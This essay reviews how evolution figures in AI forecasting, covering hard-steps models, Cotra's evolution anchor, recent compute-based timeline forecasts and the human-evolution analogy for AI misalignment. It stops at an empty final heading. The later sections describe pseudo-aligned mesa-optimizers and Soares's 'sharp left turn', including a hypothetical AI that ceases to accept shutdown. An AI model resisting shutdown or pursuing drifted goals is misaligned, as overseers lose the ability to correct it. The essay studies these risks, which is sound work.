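No other animal has reached human-level intelligence. The brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that do not scale up, much as a chess program beats people at chess but cannot easily learn to do anything else. Humans may also have prevented other species from reaching it, because they drove many species to extinction and took over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually does this, most civilizations will be the only one on their planet, even where human-level intelligence evolves easily.

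Shulman's slides list three possibilities that animal intelligence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, a very hard step may separate animals like crows from humans, or their shared ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain by luck. Choosing between them requires a different kind of evidence.

### Hard steps and how long they take

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of our evolution suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun's increasing brightness will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Biologists don't know how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, but nothing obvious ties that time to the lifetime of a star, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If intelligence typically took much less time than Earth's habitable period, it should have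 appeared early. It appeared late, so Carter inferred that it typically takes much longer than that period and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

The inference counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. Carter supposed that the difficulty came from a few "hard steps", which are steps that intelligence requires and that would each take, on average, longer than the whole time available.

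The economist Robin Hanson illustrated how such steps behave with an example about locks. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, the actual times would show roughly which lock was which. But suppose each person has one hour for all five, and you hear only about those who succeed. In one such success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks are recognisable, but the other three look alike, although the hardest of them is expected to take a hundred times as long as the easiest. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

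The time left over at the end of the hour tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. Many hard locks would therefore leave very little time to spare. For planets, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is

(t / T)^n.

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produce it would do so as early as Earth did, as Hanson calculated. Shulman and Bostrom put the likely number of hard steps below eight. This limit is soft, because an outcome with a 21% chance is not very surprising, and it takes fourteen steps to bring the share below 5%. But the model does rule out hundreds of steps.

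The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can lie close together. Humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step has happened since. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six would lie at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the final 6 million years would be about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%.

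This gives the timelines argument some support, because most of the hard steps would be ones such as the origin of life, which engineers with computers can skip. Shulman drew a more worrying conclusion, that if the difficulty lay so early in evolution, human-level AI might follow machines at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee with little warning.

But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step since the chimpanzee split could account for all of the 1 in 10^1000, just as the million-year lock takes about as long to open as the ten-hour lock in a successful attempt. The model also leaves out dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly all designs stop improving at the level of a worm, and whichever design comes first fills the niches. Intelligence would then be very rare, but the dates on the lucky planets would look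 the same. Engineers might also reach dead ends, though they can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) questioned whether hard steps exist in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*). They compared the lists of candidate steps proposed since Carter and found that the five most popular were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. On conservative dates, the gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, which is the even spacing Carter's model predicts.

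However, the main evidence that each event was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues gave other explanations for that. Other lineages may have evolved the same trait and died out without a trace. For a long time, biologists thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done so independently about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised their fossils.

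The first organisms to evolve an ability can also prevent others from evolving it later. They may occupy the available niches and outcompete newcomers, or they may destroy the conditions in which the ability arose. For example, life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and organisms later added oxygen to it, so life could not start again in the same way.

Mills and colleagues proposed that humans appeared late because Earth was unsuitable until late. If complex cells and animals could not evolve until the oceans and atmosphere changed, those changes would explain the timing without any improbable evolutionary step. They presented this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and said they had not falsified that model. If they are right, Carter's argument that intelligence must be rare loses its main support, and the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve becomes more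 plausible. Engineers building AI would not have to wait for these environmental changes.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, mentions this alternative and calls it defensible, but keeps the hard steps and adds environmental delays to them. In the original model, the expected date of the last of n steps is n × T/(n + 1). Watson added Δ, the total time after the earlier steps during which the next could not yet happen:

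expected date of the last step = (n × T + Δ) / (n + 1).

If T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through it, the original formula gives four steps. If Δ is 1.5 billion years, the number falls to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates for the steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

Watson proposed testing the two views by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets. If there were no hard steps, many planets with life should eventually develop atmospheres rich in oxygen. If photosynthesis that produces oxygen was a hard step, astronomers will almost certainly find none. Some lifeless processes also produce oxygen, so astronomers should look for it together with methane, which would not last long alongside oxygen unless something replenished it. These observations would be evidence about photosynthesis but only indirectly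 about brains, which matter far more for AI.

The disagreement matters most for the human step. Watson counts it as hard because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was even unique. They noted that other animals use tools, solve problems and have learned traditions, and that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our species eliminated its competitors. Every list of hard steps they surveyed includes *Homo sapiens*, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) counts both symbolic language and the genetic code as bottlenecks, which is close to the pair Carter named in 1983.

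The dates do not settle whether human intelligence was a hard step, because the answer depends on when the wait for it began. In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil argued that the change from apes to humans was too fast to be a hard step, since it took only a few million years when hundreds of millions remained. That is persuasive if only apes could take the step, because a hard step should usually have used up much more of the available time. But if many kinds of animal could have taken it, as Watson supposes, the wait lasted about 500 million years, which is consistent with a hard step. That is still only about a third of the time between the start of the wait and the end of Earth's habitability. The original formula then gives about half a step, so the dates fit one hard step or none.

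### How far the objection goes

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection from selection effects almost disappears under self-indication, which gives a negligible probability that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve. Under self-sampling, the objection is only moderately weakened, because the evidence is mixed and gives perhaps moderate support to the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Convergent evolution and the limit on the number of steps rule out many particular ways in which it might have been hard. Extreme difficulty remains consistent with the evidence, mainly if it lies in one step near the end or in an unnoticed property of early nervous systems. Shulman adds in his slides that, without self-indication, the evidence is not strong enough to overwhelm someone's prior beliefs.

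This seems about right, and later work on hard steps changes it only a little. Mills and colleagues make it more plausible that our evolution was easy, and Watson leaves open that the human step took extreme luck, but neither rules out the possibility that matters most to an engineer.

### Correcting the evolution anchor

Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate of the computation that nervous systems did on Earth, where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution fails to do this on most planets, rerunning it once would probably fail too. Erdil proposed dividing the figure by p, the probability that this much computation is enough. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a thousand, the estimate becomes 10^44 FLOP. But selection effects make it very hard to show that p is not tiny, and he worried that this could make the anchor worthless as an upper bound.

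A commenter objected that p exaggerates the cost, because running evolution for longer on one planet is much more useful than starting again on many. Erdil partly agreed and worked out the saving with the hard-steps model. If the chance of success grows as t^n, raising it from p to about 1 takes (1/p)^(1/n) times as long. He took p to be 10^-20, from Hanson's later work on how far apart expanding civilizations are likely to be, and n to be about 10. The time then grows a hundredfold. The same formula with other numbers of steps, applied to 10^41 FLOP, gives very different results:

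| Hard steps | Extra time needed | Corrected anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 times | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 7 | 700 times | 7 × 10^43 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 FLOP |

With fewer hard steps, each step must be less likely, so the correction is larger. Watson's two or three steps would therefore require a much larger correction to the anchor than Hanson's ten. In an infinite universe, p could also be far smaller than 10^-20, and the correction could then be larger than any in the table.

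All of these figures are calculated as if an engineer had to repeat every hard step, but the anchor covers only the period since nervous systems appeared. If evolution got lucky in the origin of life, photosynthesis or complex cells, a program that starts from simple nervous systems doesn't need to repeat that luck, and 10^41 needs no correction for it. Erdil thought evolution had probably been lucky somewhere, since we see no other civilizations, but that the luck might all lie in steps AI research doesn't need to repeat. If it lies between apes and humans, he wrote, evolutionary arguments cannot put a good bound on the computation AI needs.

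Ahuja and Schmidt credit Erdil with a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which turns the anchor into a range from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The top of that range is a reasonable allowance for moderate luck, but not for extreme luck. Considering only the price of compute, the top figure would delay an evolution-sized run by about 50 years. Like the other upward revisions of the anchor, this matters far more for Karnofsky's upper bound than for Cotra's median.

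## How much do today's AI timelines still rest on evolution?

Cotra's 2020 forecast put transformative AI at about 2050. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the anchors had held up well and that the forecast's error came from Cotra's estimate of how fast developers would reach them.

### Why the forecast was too late

Forecasters measure the growth of AI in effective compute, which is the FLOP in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander took his figures from John Crox's 2025 report card, which checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

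Both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. The largest error was in algorithms, which were forecast to become 30% more efficient each year but became 200% more efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about three quarters of the total error. A smaller error was that neither forecast allowed for longer training runs.

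Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, because she expected a narrow task with a clear benchmark to be easier to improve on than a transformative one. The actual rate was a halving about every eight months. Alexander's explanation is that the image task was easy and researchers had already found most of the improvements, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve.

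A simple calculation shows how much more the growth rate matters than the choice of anchor. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If effective compute grew steadily from there, it would reach the anchors' median values in these years:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
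| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the third column because she expected growth to slow. Growth probably must slow, since companies cannot keep multiplying their spending, so the last column's dates for the higher anchors are probably too early as well. But changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years, while at the faster rate even switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor moves the date by only six.

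Alexander reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He argued that the anchors at the two extremes roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, he had already given the lifetime anchor more weight, dropped the genome anchor, cut the spending limit tenfold and made several other changes, which together moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. His 2026 article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of Cotra's 10^41, the figure he used in 2022, but this error doesn't affect his conclusion.

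He also argued that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, since AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and still fall short of AGI. This argument is weaker than it looks because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, while he relied on figures for the length of tasks the finished model can do. A model could learn to do day-long tasks from practice on much shorter ones.

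Training runs still use far less computation than the evolution anchor. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 30 times the unadjusted estimate for one human lifetime, 10^24, but more than 300 times below Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor and about 3 × 10^15 times below the evolution anchor. If the largest runs have since grown 3.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for growth in computation alone, they would now use about 10^27 FLOP, still about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

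Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so it is fairer to compare them with effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress since then. The largest runs of 2026 are probably around 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, well past the lifetime anchor. No AI system has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

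### Does biology tell us anything about the date?

If the choice of anchor hardly matters, perhaps biological quantities don't belong in a forecast. Yudkowsky argued that they don't in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and a forecaster from about 2006 who had estimated that all brains before modern humans performed 10^43 operations.

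According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be plotted on a graph. Evolution provides one data point about the computing power needed, and it comes from a method quite unlike anything engineers would use.

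His main example was energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, and he thought people found that comparison more convincing only because they know less about computation.

He also thought the estimate of 10^43 was predictably too high. It was attractive because rerunning evolution requires no idea of how to design a mind. But as knowledge accumulates and researchers look for more efficient methods, the computation required by the most efficient known method should fall. A forecaster who treats 10^43 as a median, equally likely to be too high or too low, ignores this.

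He also concluded that skilled enough builders could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than a brain performs. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequence of steps can imitate many slow parallel ones more easily than the reverse. The brain also uses about half a million times more energy than the minimum that physics requires for its computation.

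Karnofsky replied that Cotra's method sets a soft upper bound, so it assumes only that the expensive route whose cost it estimates would work, not that developers will take it. Yudkowsky suspected that the route would not work, and that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender.

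Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about the history of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict AI in thirty years, and Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years and that some people who had studied the report had medians under fifteen years. He also thought that Moravec's 1988 forecast of AI between 2010 and 2020 looked good compared with the common view at the time that AI was nowhere near.

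Events since 2021 have partly supported both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable, which favours Karnofsky. He mentions one sharp change, around 2024, when developers let models do more computation while answering, but he did not think it was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. However, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too slow. He pointed out that it made the methods of 2006 only about 50 times less efficient than those of 2021. If that were true, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times as much computing, yet at the time they could barely train a network with a dozen layers.

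Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the biological anchors give them no positive reason to change their mind. This concession matters more now because many such reasons come from measurement, while few did then.

### What forecasters use instead

Crox's revision of Davidson's model shows AI timelines coming to rely less on biology. Epoch AI's growth figures alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander credits them with the whole move to 2030, but the rest came from Crox's new estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Davidson's model had taken its requirement, 10^36 FLOP, from the biological anchors method, while Crox based his on existing AI systems. He judged that the systems of 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate of how much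 more compute it takes to get from a small share of tasks to all of them. This gave a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The 2.5% was a rough judgement, but it did not depend on comparisons with animals.

Epoch AI also has a forecasting model that, like Cotra's, combines investment, the price of computing, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement. It sets an upper limit on the requirement using scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls as its training grows.

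The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has gone further. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The group relied on measurements of AI systems' time horizons by the testing organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in computing probably drove this trend, so the trend should slow if that growth does. These forecasts therefore still emphasise compute, as Cotra did, but they don't use her biological anchors.

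The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and added two methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

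One of the new methods uses how much AI speeds up engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI already makes coding at the leading companies 2 times as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

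The starting speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the date in this calculation about a year later. The five-month doubling time is also partly a judgement, since Anthropic's surveys suggested a faster rate but its staff may overrate their own tools.

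The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and the forecasters guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs, and they said they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

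None of these inputs would change if biologists found that human intelligence had been far harder or easier to evolve than they thought. The forecasts still rely on biology only for the assumption that AGI is possible, and the existence of human brains is enough to support that. Yudkowsky accepted this much, and predicted that people would eventually build AGI because brains show that the problem can be solved.

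### Does pretraining do the work of evolution?

Evolution still matters in a newer dispute about how efficiently AI systems learn. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training usually takes about six FLOP per weight for each word or piece of a word, so the model processed about 10^13 of them. Someone who read three words a second for 30 years without sleeping would read about 3 × 10^9 words, a few thousand times fewer.

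One explanation for why people need less text than language models is that people do not start from nothing. As Astral Codex Ten put it in 2022, the structure of the brain already contains assumptions about what to look for in the world, so a person's training includes what their ancestors went through. On this view, pretraining does for a language model what evolution did for the brain. So the model's need for so much text does not indicate a defect, and its pretraining should be compared with evolution's 10^41 FLOP. Pretraining takes very little compute by that comparison, which favours short timelines.

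The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 500 times that many weights. Evolution therefore cannot have stored anything like as many facts in the genome as pretraining puts into a network. It could have stored a plan for a brain that learns quickly, along with drives that direct the learning. People also learn to read and do algebra from relatively few examples, though both skills are too recent for natural selection to have prepared the brain for them specifically. If evolution's main contribution was an efficient way of learning, pretraining does not replace it. Developers would still have to discover one, and more text and larger networks might not be enough.

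This turns evolution into an argument for longer timelines. A trend measured on coding tasks, where companies can produce plenty of practice material and check answers automatically, may not extend to work where experience is scarce. Cotra's genome anchor puts the computation needed to find such a compact design at 10^33 FLOP, but Alexander doubted that developers, unlike evolution, would have time to let each candidate grow into a brain.

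The argument has two weak points. An AI company pays for inefficient learning only once, because it can copy the trained model, whereas every child has to learn separately. Companies might also build systems that automate coding and much of AI research without human-like learning, and then use those systems to look for a way to achieve it.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, except those about data efficiency and continual learning on the job. He would not have been surprised if AI were still far from human level on either, though he thought it might reach human level on both in only a few years. His colleague Eli Lifland put his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. In August 2026, Lifland still expected data shortages to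 lengthen timelines a bit.

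## How do human goals become evidence that trained AI will have the wrong ones?

Forecasters now estimate AI timelines largely from measurements of AI systems rather than from evolution. The argument about misalignment still relies more on evolution, because its proponents regard it as the only known search that has produced a general intelligence. They argue that selection for inclusive fitness left humans with other goals, and that training may do the same to AI systems. The full argument also covers how human drives diverged from fitness.

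1. Under ancestral conditions, satisfying the drives for sweet food, sex and status usually raised fitness.
2. Conditions changed much faster than natural selection could adjust the drives.
3. People still follow the drives, which now often lead away from fitness.
4. Training also selects by results, so it may give an AI system drives that match the measured error only under the conditions of training. In new conditions, the system would follow the drives.

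### From fitness to drives

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) illustrates the first three steps with taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were the scarcest of the foods people most needed, and liking them led people to eat them. Human taste buds have not changed since, but shops now sell ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste of sugar with almost no calories. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness itself, someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

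The essay borrows Tooby and Cosmides's point that evolution's "goal" is not a goal of the organism, and extends it to tools. A screwdriver exists because a designer wanted to turn screws, but that purpose is in the designer's mind, not in the metal, so the screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a different screw. If this carries over to AI, a developer's reason for training a network is not automatically a goal inside the network.

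In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not produce creatures that care only about fitness. Such creatures are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew they needed food to reproduce, and they would never invent condoms. But animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason far ahead. An animal can easily learn to return to a tree whose apples taste good, even though it cannot work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that keeps it alive through winter to mate in spring.

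When human ancestors began to plan, it took only a small change for them to plan how to get what they already found rewarding. Rebuilding the brain to pursue fitness would have been a much larger change. It would also have required an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, which no human had before the twentieth century. A creature that tried to maximize its fitness without understanding what contributes to it would have done badly.

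Part of this explanation applies only to evolution. Yudkowsky wrote that a human engineer who had just invented a reasoning creature would have replaced its old drives with explicit knowledge of what raises fitness, so it would not use condoms. Natural selection could not redesign a whole brain at once. Alone, the 2007 explanation is a reason to expect engineers to do better than evolution. But people who train neural networks do not write the finished mind either, so they are not in the position of Yudkowsky's engineer. To apply to AI, the argument needs reasons for goals to diverge that also hold for training.

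### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offered such reasons and the vocabulary that most later writers use. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it was.

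Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues called it the base optimizer, and they called the standard it selects by, such as low measured error, the base objective. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* was meant as the opposite of *meta*), and the objective that guides its own search is the mesa-objective. In evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer, inclusive fitness is the base objective and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. Natural selection also produced plants, but they only carry out fixed responses, so they are not mesa-optimizers. The term is narrower than "inner algorithm", which covers every trained network.

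Two formulas describe how the objectives are related:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for its behaviour, O_base for the base objective, O_mesa for the network's own objective (the mesa-objective), and E for an average over situations. In the first formula, training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network behaves in whatever way scores best on its mesa-objective. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through behaviour, and it cannot select between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

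For example, developers might train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will skilfully find its way to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues called such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the objective it was trained on in the training data but not everywhere else.

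"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two problems that developers face. The outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective, the one used in training, that captures what the developers intend. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective, the one the trained system pursues, match the base objective. The argument from human goals concerns only the inner problem, since evolution had no programmer who might have chosen the wrong measure. If the argument is sound, an AI system could have the wrong goals even if its developers had found a perfect measure of what they wanted.

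Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons why a search might find proxies, which are goals that merely go along with the base objective:

- **Missing information.** The training data may fit many objectives, of which only one is the base objective.
- **Computation.** A proxy saves work. A child who cared only about fitness would have to figure out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this unnecessary.
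- **Simplicity.** Nothing that early humans saw or heard could have taught them about genes, so evolution would have had to build in a detailed model of inheritance. Food and pain are much simpler to specify because they relate directly to what the senses detect.
- **Order of development.** An agent with a proxy only has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. An agent with the base objective probably also has to understand how the proxy affects that objective, so a search that improves a design piece by piece is likely to find the proxy first.

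Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. Hubinger and colleagues noted that evolution has to specify the brain through DNA, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about what people want, whereas early humans had no information about genes, so simplicity is a weaker reason for it to acquire proxies. Missing information is the most robust reason because it doesn't depend on biology, and the maze example illustrates it without relying on natural selection.

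A network that is not an optimizer has no mesa-objective, so the argument also needs a reason to expect optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues offered a simple model in which training has a fixed amount of "optimization power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible behaviours. Training can spend it on preparing responses to N different situations, or on producing a network that searches for good responses itself. If the network contributes x bits of search in each situation, and a network capable of that much search costs training f(x) bits out of a total of P, then each situation receives

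(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that producing a network capable of 10 bits of search uses 100 of that. With 5 situations, prepared responses get 200 bits per situation, while the searching network gets 180 + 10 = 190. With 100 situations, prepared responses get 10 bits per situation and the searching network gets 9 + 10 = 19. The more varied the environment, the more training favours a network that searches.

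This model is rough, and Hubinger and colleagues said it makes many questionable assumptions. They called evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they did not expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". They also said that the AI systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

### From possibility to prediction

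Yudkowsky drew much stronger conclusions from the same example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that training a system hard on an exact measure does not make it keep pursuing that measure in new conditions. His example was that humans do not explicitly pursue fitness, which he called "the only case we know about". He added that there were deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again.

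Yudkowsky expected abilities to carry over to new situations better than intended goals do. His main theoretical reason was that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the measured error until training fixes the belief. Training doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as the goal leads to good results in the situations that training covers. There are also many goals that a system could hold consistently, but roughly one correct answer about what the world is like.

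He also expected fast gains in AI's abilities to break many safeguards at once, much as he thought many of the conditions that had kept human drives in line with fitness failed at about the same time. By his account, human general intelligence took off over about 50,000 years, and farming appeared some 40,000 years into that period without separating human behaviour from fitness. The separation came later, in a burst of new technology that included contraception.

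Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than DNA. He wrote that people who raise it give great weight to the cases in which a search did not produce general intelligence, and little to the one case in which it did. He is right that one relevant case can matter more than many irrelevant ones. But this does not show whether the bottleneck helped cause humans to acquire proxies, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested.

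Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic's essay, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, calls the evolution analogy their primary argument that methods relying on gradient descent cannot align AI, again with contraception as the example. The critic thinks training a model for a chosen task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter deals with, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim the two are identical.

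### The sharp left turn

Soares had already used human evolution to support two predictions in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some team to eventually build an AI system that can apply its abilities far outside its training, and that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks the system probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

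Soares predicts that, at the same moment, the system's good behaviour will turn out to be shallow. Our ape ancestors could not reason about fitness. When humans became able to, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. Soares calls this combination of a leap in ability and a failure of alignment the "sharp left turn".

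He explains it by comparing good reasoning to a well that systems fall into. Many kinds of training teach a system to reason accurately, so they all push it towards the same place. But a system can use accurate reasoning to pursue almost any goal, and nothing pulls its goals as strongly towards what the developers want. Greater ability can also undo earlier training. A system cannot achieve most goals if it is shut down, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to work around any training that made it accept shutdown.

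Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the "sharp left turn". It still judges evidence accurately in the new conditions, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

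This is the clearest example of one evolutionary story supporting beliefs about both AI's arrival and its goals. The first half is about how abruptly AI will become powerful, rather than the year. Soares argues that humans broke sharply with the trend in animal abilities, since their machines fly faster, fly higher and carry more than any animal. Someone who expects the same from AI will expect less warning than a smooth trend would provide. The second half uses humans as evidence about AI's goals.

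The two halves of Soares's prediction are logically independent. An AI system could become powerful suddenly and keep the goals its developers intended, or its goals could drift while its abilities improve slowly. The second case would be much less dangerous, because developers could notice the drift and retrain the system. The prediction is so pessimistic because Soares expects AI to become powerful suddenly and its goals to drift at the same time.

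On Yudkowsky's dates, tens of thousands of years passed between the start of the human takeoff and the spread of contraception, so they happened together only by the slow standards of natural selection. At 25 years per generation, the full 50,000 years is only about 2,000 generations, which gave natural selection little opportunity to correct human drives. Whether developers would have equally little opportunity depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how often they test and retrain it. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to people imagining AI systems with different amounts of autonomy and supervision.

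Soares listed some objections to the leap in ability: natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, humans may not have been so far above earlier trends, and their advantage may have come from culture, which AI systems would not gain a second time. He chose not to argue against them in detail. Quintin Pope developed the objection about culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that both the leap and the divergence had causes specific to evolution.

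### What one case can support

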